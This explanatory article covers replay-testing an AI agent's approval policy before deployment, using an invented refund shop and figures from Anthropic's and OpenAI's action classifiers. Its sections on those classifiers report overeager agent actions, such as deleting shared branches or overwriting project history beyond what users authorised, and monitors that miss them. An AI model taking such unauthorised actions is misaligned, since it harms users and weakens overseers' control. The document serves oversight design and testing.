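# Testing an approval policy for AI agents by replaying requests before deployment

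## What an approval policy does and how a replay tests it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by operating other software. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a function name (say, "issue refund") and its arguments (an order number, an amount), and the surrounding program carries the call out. An approval policy is a set of rules, or sometimes a separate model, that gives each requested action a verdict of allow, deny or escalate before the program carries it out. Escalating an action means holding it until a person decides on it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, defines the policy as what controls when the agent must stop and ask.

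The effect of changing such a policy is hard to judge from the wording of its rules. A looser limit lets more actions run without human review, while a tighter one sends more of them to people, who may stop reading them carefully. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts changes to an agent's guardrails in the highest of three risk tiers, along with increases in its autonomy. It advises teams to run automated checks before anyone approves such a change. A replay test can be one of those checks. The tester gives stored requests to the draft policy and records its verdicts without running any of the actions.

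### One request, from proposal to outcome

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among the high-stakes operations that need oversight. In an invented example, a shop's customer-service agent issues refunds and edits payout records, the stored bank details the shop uses to send customers money. The shop's old policy escalates refunds above $200 and lets everything else run. The draft policy escalates refunds above $1,000 and every edit to a payout record.

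| Request | Old policy | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $150 | allow | allow |
| Refund of $640 | escalate | allow |
| Refund of $1,400 | escalate | escalate |
| Edit to a payout record | allow | escalate |

Suppose a customer writes that a $640 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and proposes a refund. No money has moved yet. The proposal is a request, which consists of the proposed action, its arguments and whatever context the policy reads. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for intercepting agents' actions, gives a fairly full list of what a request record can hold: the action category, tool name, plain-language description, parameters, raw command text, session identifier and time.

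The policy then evaluates the request. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the product of that name, treats the verdict as a function of the action, the policy version and the state of the system at that moment. Software first rewrites the action into a standard form, so that calls that differ only in the order of their fields get the same verdict. In the paper's sample trace, version 12 of a policy holds a request to send an email for a person to review. Repeating the request with the same policy and state gives the same verdict, but a tighter policy or a change in the state turns it into a denial. If a tester replays a stored action without its original state and gets a different verdict, they therefore cannot tell whether the policy or the state caused the change.

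An allowed refund goes through at once. If the policy denies it, the agent typically gets an error back and can try something else. If the policy escalates it, the run stops. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the software looks for calls to sensitive tools in the code the agent has written, pauses when it finds one, and resumes only after approval. The shop's reviewer would see the $640 refund in a queue and approve or reject it.

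All this happens outside the model that proposed the refund. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only shape what the model attempts. An offline test depends on that separation, because it lets anyone who has the stored request run the policy on it without running the agent.

### What current products stop for

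*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent works. They mostly ask about single commands or calls. For example, Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks about terminal commands, and ChatGPT asks about calls to outside services. Claude Code also shows proposed file edits as a comparison of old and new text. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of a whole plan and later of the finished code change. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ask when the agent needs more access than its sandbox allows. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

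The trigger for the prompt varies as much as its subject. Some products in the survey show a prompt before every action in their default or restricted mode. Others do so only when an action crosses the sandbox boundary, matches a list of dangerous patterns or has an estimated risk above a set level. The reviewer can usually answer yes or no, and can often choose to allow the same kind of action from then on. Choosing that option changes the policy, so a tester who replays past requests needs to know which of these grants were in force at the time.

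The survey rests on public documentation, and products change quickly. According to the survey, Claude Code asks about every shell command, but Anthropic's current documentation lists read-only commands, such as those that print a file or list a folder, that run without a prompt in the standard manual mode. Many of the products are also coding agents, whose prompts concern commands and files. A shop deciding where to set a refund limit will find approval mechanisms in the survey but very little about what the limit should be.

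### Rules, scores and models

People most often write a policy as a list of fixed rules that the program checks in order. In the standard arrangement, which Huang and Zhou (2026) describe in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, deny rules come first and have absolute priority, allow rules then pass low-risk actions, and whatever remains goes to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. An action that nobody foresaw goes to a reviewer under this arrangement, whereas the shop's policies allow anything they do not mention.

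The order of the checks can change a verdict even when the rules stay the same. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. The agent program described in Docker's *Permissions* checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose the shop writes one rule that allows refunds and another that asks about refunds above $1,000. A $1,400 refund waits for a person under Claude Code's order but runs under Docker's, because there it matches the allow rule first. Docker also lets the user choose what happens to calls that match no rule. For those calls, strict mode always asks, balanced mode runs the ones labeled "safe" and asks about the others, restricted mode denies the others without asking, and autonomous mode runs them all.

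A second form of policy computes a risk score and compares it with a threshold. T-Systems' *Approvals & HITL*, the manual of an agent platform, describes a score from 0 to 100 for every tool call. Calls that score 39 or less run without review, and the platform pauses any call that scores above the operator's threshold. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives a smaller example. Each tool has a base risk, coded 0 for low, 1 for medium, 2 for high and 3 for critical. The system adjusts this number for the circumstances of the call, keeps the result between 0 and 3, and requires approval at 2 or above. Creating one support ticket is low risk and creating 50 in a batch is medium risk, so both run without approval. The system blocks any operation that reaches into another customer organization's data, whatever its score.

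*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for that kind of exception in general. It recommends that a score weigh the type of action, the sensitivity of the resource, any influence from untrusted text, the chain of delegation behind the request and departures from the agent's usual behavior. The score should not replace fixed checks for non-negotiable limits, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the organization without explicit approval. This seems right for the shop too. If every edit to a payout record must reach a person, a fixed rule guarantees it even when the score would have come out low.

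Scores and rules can both miss problems that only appear across several requests. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) ran 500 requests, each acceptable on its own, through a policy engine that judged each one in isolation, and it approved them all. A version that kept a history let 2 run autonomously, began escalating after 3 actions and began denying after 11. Fernandez built the workload to expose this gap, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are not an estimate of how often it matters. The shop's draft has the same gap, since it would let twenty $900 refunds to one customer all run. Replaying requests through a policy that keeps a history also requires running them in their original order.

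In the third form, a model judges each request. Codex offers this as Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the main agent works inside its sandbox and requests approval when it needs to cross the boundary. The program sends that request to a separate reviewer agent instead of stopping to ask the user. The reviewer reads the exact action and a compact transcript of the conversation and relevant tool calls, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It returns a decision with a rationale. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer route or ask the user, and three denials in a row end the turn. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations.

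Auto-review uses a model instead of a person to allow or deny requests. A fixed rule, the sandbox boundary, determines which actions need approval, and the model reviews only those. A test of such a policy can stop after the boundary check or continue to the model's answer, and the two give different counts. Claude Code has a comparable mode in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Both products are in tension with the claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, because a model now makes the last decision before execution for some requests. The claim is not plainly false, though, because the sandbox and the fixed rules remain.

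### The two errors to find before release

The shop looks for the same mistakes whichever form the policy takes. One is a missed escalation, which is a high-value action that the policy allows without review. An action is high-value if a person should see it first because its possible harm is large or hard to undo. For example, the agent might request a $900 refund for a camera that the customer has not sent back. The old policy would have held the request, but the draft allows it because the amount is below $1,000.

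A needless escalation is a routine action that the policy sends to a person. An edit that corrects a misspelled street name in a payout record is an example: no money changes direction, and the draft holds it anyway because it holds every edit. The old policy makes both errors as well. It escalates a $210 refund for a coat that the warehouse has already received back, and it allows an edit that replaces a customer's bank account number. (A policy with deny rules can also refuse something that ought to run, but the shop's two policies have no deny rules.)

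The test finds these errors by comparing the draft's verdict on each request with the expected verdict, which is the answer the policy's owners agreed on before the test. "Allow" on the camera refund is a mistake only because the owners had agreed that a person should see that request.

Raising or lowering a single limit usually reduces one error and increases the other. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) reports a steep tradeoff for scores meant to distinguish attacks on an agent from legitimate tool use. At thresholds that flagged none of the authorized actions, a scorer using the model Llama caught 12 of 48 unauthorized ones, and a scorer using Gemma caught 18. These rates come from attack detectors tested on a small set of matched cases, so they can't be used to estimate error rates for refunds. But a dollar limit has the same weakness wherever it is set, because the refund amount doesn't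 indicate whether the customer returned the camera.

### How a replay differs from other tests

Developers normally begin with unit tests of single rules. They write a request by hand, such as a refund of $1,000.01, and check that the rule returns "escalate". These tests are quick to write and catch mistakes such as a reversed comparison or a misspelled tool name, but they can pass while the policy fails. In the example with Docker's order of checks, the allow rule and the ask rule each work correctly alone, yet the $1,400 refund still runs. A replay puts whole requests through the whole policy. If the requests come from the shop's log, the replay also counts how many of last month's refunds would have received a different verdict, which hand-written tests can't do.

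In shadow mode, the draft policy runs on live requests and logs its verdicts while the old policy stays in force. The requests are current, and the draft reads the real state of the shop's systems instead of a stored copy. But the shop has to wait for requests to arrive, and if edits to payout records are rare, it may take weeks to see a handful. The wait starts again each time the shop revises the draft, whereas a replay can run the same requests again the same afternoon.

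"Replay" can also mean running the agent itself again from a recording. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that supports this and answers tool calls from the recording where it can. Any other call might act on the world a second time, so the system sorts these calls by what they could change. Calls that change nothing always run. The operator must set a separate flag to permit each of the other types, which are calls that only read, calls that write, calls with effects outside the system, and calls of unknown type. A replay test of an approval policy needs no such precautions because it never runs a tool.

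Re-running the agent can produce new requests. If the draft policy denies or holds a request, the model may phrase its next call differently or give up. A replay test uses fixed requests and produces only verdicts. For the $640 coffee machine, the verdict is "escalate" under the old policy and "allow" under the draft. The results don't include a reviewer's decision or the agent's next move.

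## Deciding which requests should reach a person

The policy's owners have to decide on the expected verdicts before they see what the draft policy does. Otherwise the draft's verdicts will start to look like the right ones.

### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

Owners can begin with four properties of an action: how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, who would bear the harm, and whether the user asked for the action. An action can be low-risk by one of these measures and high-risk by another. An employee can restore an old bank account number in a payout record within a minute, but a payment already sent to the new account may be gone. A mistaken refund costs the shop money, whereas a mistaken edit to a payout record can cost a customer who took no part in the conversation. A refund that the customer explicitly requested deserves less suspicion than one the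 agent proposed after reading a forwarded email.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions run, but the operator gets a notice. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The shop has no notice tier. In a replay, such a tier would count as "allow" because the action runs without waiting for approval.

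AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a stricter baseline, based on the kind of operation. Only read-only operations run without a person. Low-risk writes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Read literally, this sends every refund to a person, including the one for $150, whereas under the three tiers the shop could class small refunds as low-risk and let them run. AWS's guidance therefore doesn't settle where a refund becomes high-risk for the shop.

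Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a guard for a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible and needs the user's approval, while scrolling never is and simply runs. Clicking a button could be either, so a language model judges each click by four criteria:

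- whether it has real-world consequences for the user's safety or security
- whether it is irreversible or hard to undo
- whether it affects data integrity, privacy or important system state
- whether it affects other users or outside parties in any impactful way

A "yes" on any of the four criteria is enough to require approval, and the model must also require it when unsure. Most refunds would arguably meet the last criterion. None of the criteria concerns whether the user asked for the action, although the model sees the preceding history. The criteria suit an assistant whose user is at the screen, but a shop with hundreds of refunds a day needs a clearer rule for which ones require approval.

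Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which requests should reach a person. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades tools on a five-step scale that runs from actions with an exact inverse to actions that use something up or have effects outside the system. The middle steps cover actions that someone can only compensate for at a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The paper's gate refused any call that changed data if it found no complete way to recover or if the recovery score was below 0.80. In simulated airline service, four of six agent models earned higher task rewards with the gate than without it, but in retail, five of the six did worse. Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, so the gate may have been right to refuse some of those calls. But as Kang and colleagues point out, the recovery score doesn't measure whether the user authorized the action.

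### When a review is worth its cost

None of these schemes yields a refund limit in dollars, but a comparison of costs does. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of one review. Let d be the reviewer catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Allowing the action costs p × L on average. Escalating it costs c plus the losses that slip past the reviewer, p × L × (1 − d). Escalating is therefore cheaper when

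p × L × d > c.

A $1,000 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $10. Having someone paid $40 an hour review it for six minutes costs $4. If the reviewer stops half of the bad refunds, the review saves $5 on average, so the refund should go to a person. But researchers have measured a catch rate as low as 13.6%. At that rate the review saves only $1.36, and the shop does better to issue the refund without review.

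At these values of p and c, a $1,000 refund is worth reviewing only if reviewers catch more than 40% of the bad ones. The break-even refund is $800 when they catch half and about $2,900 when they catch 13.6%. The draft's $1,000 limit therefore makes sense only if reviewers are fairly attentive.

Some refunds are also more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose 10% of refunds are wrong when the goods should have been returned but haven't been. Reviewing the $900 camera refund then saves $45 on average if d is 50%, and $12.24 even if d is 13.6%.

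Versions of this rule are common in research on when software should hand a case to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives one for programs that read invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when the chance that a field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. If r equals p × (1 − d), this condition matches the one above. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes a reviewer who is never wrong, which gives a threshold of 1 − c/L. For the $1,000 refund, that means escalating whenever the chance of being right is below 99.6%. The threshold drops to 99.2% with d at 50%, and to about 97% with d at 13.6%.

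The agent is a poor source for p. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions and choose whether to act on them or escalate, then inferred each model's confidence from those choices. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The shop would get a better estimate by auditing a sample of past refunds.

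The rule also leaves out the good refunds that reviewers reject by mistake. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that set. In the paper's test case, predicting river temperatures dangerous to salmon, the break-even accuracy was about 93%. For an agent that decides 99% of refunds correctly, it would be 99%, which is a hard standard for a reviewer to meet. The argument for review then has to be that approving a bad refund costs far more than rejecting a good one. Even so, if a reviewer rejects 2% of good refunds and each rejection costs the shop $50 in lost business, the $5 saving falls by $0.99 to $4.01, one cent more than the review costs.

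The review cost, c, isn't fixed either. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost to the reviewer's time, because every minute spent on one item delays the others in the queue. A review that costs $4 on a quiet day therefore costs more during a busy period, such as the week after Christmas.

Some considerations don't belong in the formula. If a law or contract requires a person to sign off on an action, the expected verdict is "escalate" even when the expected saving is ten cents. Some harms, such as showing a customer's bank details to a stranger, can't be priced reliably. Lonkar would use dollar estimates only where data support them, and would otherwise sort errors into severity classes, from cosmetic to legally critical. The class depends on how the information is used, so a wrong date is a moderate problem in a search index but a critical one when it determines a filing deadline. The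 shop can treat unpriced harms similarly, by listing the actions that must always reach a person and using the formula for the rest.

### Where expected verdicts come from

The easiest labels to get are the decisions already in the shop's log. They are plentiful, but they cover only requests that the old policy escalated. The shop has decisions on refunds above $200 and none on edits to payout records, which all ran without review. Past approvals also don't show whether a request needed a person's review. The reviewer who approved a $1,400 refund decided only that the refund was fine.

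Past approvals also reflect habit. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Suppose the shop's reviewers approved 490 of the last 500 refunds they saw. A draft policy that allows all 500 would match their decisions 98% of the time, even if 20 of those approvals were mistakes. Someone has to look at the cases again to find out whether the reviewers were right.

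The same problem affects published tests. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a dataset of loan applications in which whatever the lender decided counts as correct. A model that predicts the lender's decision scores well even if the lender chose badly. Another of their datasets records whether hotel guests kept or canceled their bookings, so the models have to predict what happened rather than another person's judgment.

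Incident logs show the shop how some requests turned out, such as a payout that went to a thief's account or a refund for goods that never came back. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues for scoring both the person and the software against the truth where it eventually comes out, as in bank fraud. But incidents are few, they surface late, and the log holds only those that somebody noticed. Hindsight can also distort the verdict, because a refund can turn out badly even though nothing in the request gave cause for concern, and a risky payout edit can turn out fine. The expected verdict should rest on what the shop could have known when the agent made the request.

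A panel of people who know the business can judge which requests should reach a person, but this takes their time. How well such panels agree varies a good deal. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when labelers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether a computer-using agent's actions were aligned or fell into one of three kinds of misalignment, with a kappa of 0.84. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), three outside annotators with PhD-level training chose among four labels for the factors behind agents' actions. They agreed on 67% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.61.

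When the researchers merged those four labels into two, agreement rose to 85%, but kappa barely changed, at 0.63. One of the merged labels was rare, and people who nearly always give the common answer will often agree by chance. High-value actions are probably rare in the shop's log too. Two panelists who each marked 5% of requests as high-value at random would still agree on 90.5% of them, so the shop should report kappa alongside raw agreement.

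Turan had three language models, each playing a different character, judge whether 125 coding-agent actions were safe, needed approval or should be blocked. They agreed with a kappa of only 0.52. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The reviewers differed mainly in how much risk they would tolerate. These results are weak evidence of how people would label the actions, but the pattern is plausible. A policy's owners can decide how much risk to tolerate and put it in a written guide before anyone starts labeling.

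A language model can label thousands of requests in an afternoon, but its reliability depends on the category, and an average over all categories would hide the ones it labels poorly. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people confirmed 77% of a model's flags for attempted persuasion but only 43% of its flags for refusals. In *RideWay* (2026), people relabeled 75 agent runs without seeing the verdicts of a panel of model judges. They disagreed with the panel on seven, all from two of the four tiers of agent models.

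A vague guide limits the model as much as it limits people. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes this point about a classifier whose two human checkers couldn't agree on the categories. One put 36 of 120 items under a heading that the other used for 16. A model judge also raises a security problem, because a customer's message could mislead it. AWS advises against relying on a language model to classify risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because that content could lead it to classify the request as harmless.

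The shop could reasonably use a model to sort most of the log and have the panel label everything the model marks as high-value or doubtful. The panel should also check a random sample of the requests the model labels routine, to look for any that should have been escalated.

### The shop's panel and its disagreements

The shop appoints three people, from customer service, fraud prevention and accounting. In their guide, they define an action as high-value if it could cause an irrecoverable loss of more than $1,000 to the shop or a customer. They first try the definition on a few known requests.

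| Request | Possible irrecoverable loss | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $640 refund for a broken coffee machine, no return required | $640 | allow |
| $1,400 refund | $1,400 | escalate |
| New bank account number, with a $2,300 payout pending | $2,300 | escalate |
| Corrected street name in a payout record | none | allow |
| $900 refund for a camera, return required but not received | $900 | escalate, by exception |

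The owners had agreed that a person should see the camera request, and the cost rule supports that decision, but the possible loss is below the high-value threshold. They therefore add an exception to the guide: a refund above $200 also counts as high-value if the shop requires a return and the goods haven't arrived.

Two panelists then label each request without seeing each other's answers or the draft's verdict. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) used a more elaborate version of this procedure for chat requests that come with images, with the labels allow, warn, review and refuse. Two annotators labeled each example and agreed on about 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.755. When they disagreed, a lead adjudicator and a separate model each proposed an answer, and three people who had not been involved voted on the proposals without knowing their source. The shop can ask its third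 panelist to settle disagreements, as long as it keeps the original labels.

The reason for a disagreement determines what to do about it. Lonkar distinguishes four reasons, all of which could occur at the shop. A panelist may have misread the amount, which calls for a correction. The request itself may be ambiguous because nothing shows whether the goods came back. The guide may be unclear, so that one panelist treats a bank transfer as recoverable because banks sometimes return the money, and another doesn't. In that case, the owners have to rewrite the guide and the panel has to relabel the affected requests. Or the records may contradict each other, with the warehouse listing the camera as received and the order system listing it as missing.

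The panel needs a "cannot tell" label for ambiguous cases. Forcing an answer would mean making one up, and dropping the requests would make the test easier than real use. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act under risk, dropped eight samples from its human check, four because the context was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. Dropping them is sensible for checking labelers, but an approval policy will meet such requests in use. Lonkar recommends reporting how many cases are ambiguous and how often the system holds back on them.

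The panel should also note why it can't tell. If the log is missing a fact that the live policy would have had, the request can't test the draft fairly, and the shop should exclude it from the error counts and report how many requests it excluded. If nobody could have known the fact at the time, that is a reason for a person to review the request. The guide can then set the expected verdict to "escalate" for amounts above a stated limit, much as the Magentic-UI guard requires approval when in doubt.

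### Fixing the pass marks in writing

Before the replay, the owners also have to decide what results the policy must achieve to pass. A single score for agreement with the panel isn't enough, because it can hide serious errors. If 20 of 1,000 requests are high-value, a policy that allows everything agrees with the panel 98% of the time but misses all 20. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on a critical measure. Setting a separate limit for each serious kind of error prevents good results elsewhere from offsetting it.

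The shop's note might set these marks:

- The draft escalates at least 95% of the high-value actions.
- It misses no change of bank account number.
- It sends reviewers at most 40 requests a day, which is four hours of work at six minutes each.

The third mark prevents a draft that escalates everything from passing. It depends on how much time the reviewers have, so the shop should confirm that with them before setting it. The note should also list the versions of the draft and the labeling guide, how "cannot tell" requests count, and how many high-value requests the test needs, since a perfect score on a handful proves little. The owners date and sign the note before anyone runs the draft on the test requests.

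Penalties for errors need to be set before the results are known, because small changes to them can decide which policy scores best. Someone who has seen the results can choose penalties that lead to a particular conclusion. Turan assigned a penalty of 1 to a needless escalation, 5 to a missed action that needed approval, and 50 to a missed action that should have been blocked. The policy with the lowest total penalty for the 125 actions was to escalate nearly everything, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed that result.

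If the target is 95% and the draft catches 93% of the high-value actions, it has failed, even if 93% seems reasonable at the time. The owners can revise the draft and test it again on requests they didn't use in the revision. If they decide that 95% was the wrong target, they should write down the new one and the reason for it, and apply it to the next test.

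## Choosing the requests to replay

The shop needs different kinds of requests to test different pass marks. To check that the draft sends reviewers at most 40 requests a day, the shop needs a log of ordinary days, with each kind of request as frequent as it is in practice. To check that the draft misses no change of bank account number, the shop needs many such changes, and ordinary days may contain very few. A replay therefore usually combines recorded traffic, past incidents and made-up requests.

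### What each source can measure

Only recorded traffic shows how often something happens, so the shop has to use it to estimate the review workload and the rate of needless escalations. Recorded traffic also contains requests that nobody would think to write. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that blocks unauthorized access to web applications. Its tests used hand-written legitimate actions, a recorded session and traffic from an automated browser, which reached parts of the applications that the synthetic sets had missed. The guard blocked no legitimate request from any of these sources, but a stricter guard might have blocked some in those parts.

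The replayed requests need to resemble those the policy will be applied to. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms from detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs from two collections of agent tasks. The shop could get similarly misleading results if it tested the draft policy on refunds its human employees entered, because the agent may word and time its requests differently.

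Recorded traffic is a poor source of examples of rare harms. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI feeds past ChatGPT conversations to a new model before releasing it. The paper points out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of 1 million. Likewise, a type of fraud that the shop sees once a year is probably missing from a 90-day log.

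Replaying past incidents fills part of that gap by showing whether the draft would have stopped real mistakes. According to OpenAI, the software company Datadog tested Codex as a code reviewer by reconstructing changes that had contributed to past incidents and running Codex on each one. But a draft that stops all ten known incidents may still allow a kind of fraud that nobody at the shop has detected.

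A tester can generate any number of synthetic requests, including ones for events that haven't happened yet. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, generated 2,643 tool calls because the real calls from customers of the policy engine he sells are private. Whoever generates the requests decides how many are dangerous, so the set can't be used to estimate how many dangerous requests a reviewer would see in a day.

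Synthetic cases can also be too easy. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a test of their own detector, which had flagged 94.8% of 3,479 malicious texts. It had flagged 86.2% of the original texts, 97.0% of those placed inside a template and 99.9% of a group labeled synthetic, so the overall score depended on how many texts of each sort the set contained. The templates also revealed which texts were malicious. A rule that checked only the opening words of each text would have flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones with no false alarms.

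The remedy is to report each set separately. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RealCompanion* for a different problem, deciding whether a chatbot companion needs to recall something from an earlier conversation. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled messages required recall, which left 40 cases to study, so they built a second set with many more such messages. They use the random set to estimate how often recall is needed and the second set to measure how well systems perform when it is.

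### Anthropic's test of auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, and reports a test of it on three separate sets of actions. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

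The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Because actions that pass the first stage never reach the second, adding the second stage can only reduce the number of blocked actions, both harmless and dangerous.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
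|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized in order to finish the task. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program's code), and it also tried to delete the copies on the shared server. Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. It generated the data-leak cases, which include sending sensitive data to a web address and hiding passwords in links.

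In 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block 850 and the two stages together would block 40. However, the two stages together also let through 39 more of the 1,000 leaks and about five more of the 52 overeager actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, which none of the three sets shows. The second stage prevents about 7,800 wrong blocks for each additional overeager action it allows if one call in 10,000 is overeager, but only about 77 if one in 100 is. A wrong block also does fairly little harm here, because the agent gets the reason for the denial and can usually find another way.

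A pooled score would hide this trade-off. Over all 11,052 cases, the first stage alone is right 92.1% of the time and the full classifier 99.0%, even though the full classifier misses more of the dangerous actions in both sets. Pooling only the dangerous actions doesn't help much, because 1,000 of the 1,052 are data leaks. The full classifier's combined miss rate is 6.3%, close to its rate for leaks alone.

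The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so it is uncertain, but Anthropic calls it "the honest number." In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Cases of partial permission like this are probably hard to invent, which may be one reason the synthetic leaks were easier to catch.

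Two missing details limit what the other figures show. Fixed rules let many Claude Code actions run without the classifier's review, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include such actions. If they do, the classifier wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless calls it reviews. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it got 6.6% from 52 cases, which isn't a whole number of cases. The figure could be an average over several runs.

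### OpenAI's test of Auto-review

OpenAI also tested its own automatic reviewer, Auto-review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. To measure how often Auto-review blocks actions unnecessarily, they gave it requests from March 2026 that OpenAI employees had approved. It accepted 99.1% of them.

That figure doesn't measure safety, because a reviewer that accepts everything would score 100%. It also doesn't cleanly measure unnecessary denials. Trębacz and colleagues built Auto-review partly because users approve commands without fully understanding them, so the 0.9% it denied may include commands that should have been denied.

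OpenAI measured safety on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Its reviewer, Auto-review, denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. The 9.7% it missed can't be compared with the 17% of real cases that Anthropic's reviewer missed, because nobody has run both reviewers on the same set.

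The choice of synthetic cases also affected OpenAI's result for prompt injection. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say most of the missed cases were not serious enough to deny. They may well be right, but this is a judgment about the expected verdict, and it would be more convincing if they had recorded it before the test.

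The post also illustrates how the reviewer affects a working day. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approves 713 of them and denies 7. After four of the denials the agent continues by a safer route, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

Those 7 denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions, so OpenAI correctly reports an approval rate of around 99% in one place and 99.93% in another. The second rate would rise if the agent did more harmless work inside the sandbox. The illustration doesn't show whether the 7 denied actions were dangerous, or whether any of the other 9,993 were. OpenAI adds that the proportions depend on the use case and the sandbox setup.

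### Sampling the shop's log

The shop first checks that its log is complete. OpenAI suggests analyzing stored Auto-review sessions before changing a policy, but a list of the shop's reviewed requests would leave out every edit to a payout record. The log also has to include the requests that the old policy allowed without review, along with the state of the order and the payout record at the time of each request.

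Next, the shop chooses the period to draw requests from. Williams and colleagues note that a long period covers seasonal changes, while a recent one is more like the traffic the system will soon receive. They used a long period and later suspected that a recent one would have been better, because rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions during those months make this comparison uncertain. Older data clearly did worse in another of their tests, where forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ones.

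The shop chooses the last 90 days, which contain 20,000 requests. Suppose it pays out customers' store credit at the end of each month, and many customers correct their bank details just before. A two-week log could miss that rush, while 90 days include about three such rushes. If the period doesn't include Christmas, the shop can replay the previous January's returns and report the result separately.

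The shop can quickly run the draft policy on all 20,000 requests and count its verdicts, but people have to supply the expected verdicts, so the shop labels only a sample. Because a random sample of 1,600 would contain only about 32 edits to payout records, the shop divides the log by type of action and labels the same number of requests from each type.

| Type of request | In the log | Labeled | Weight |
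|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 | 16,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Refund above $200, up to $1,000 | 3,200 | 400 | 8 |
| Refund above $1,000 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| Edit to a payout record | 400 | 400 | 1 |

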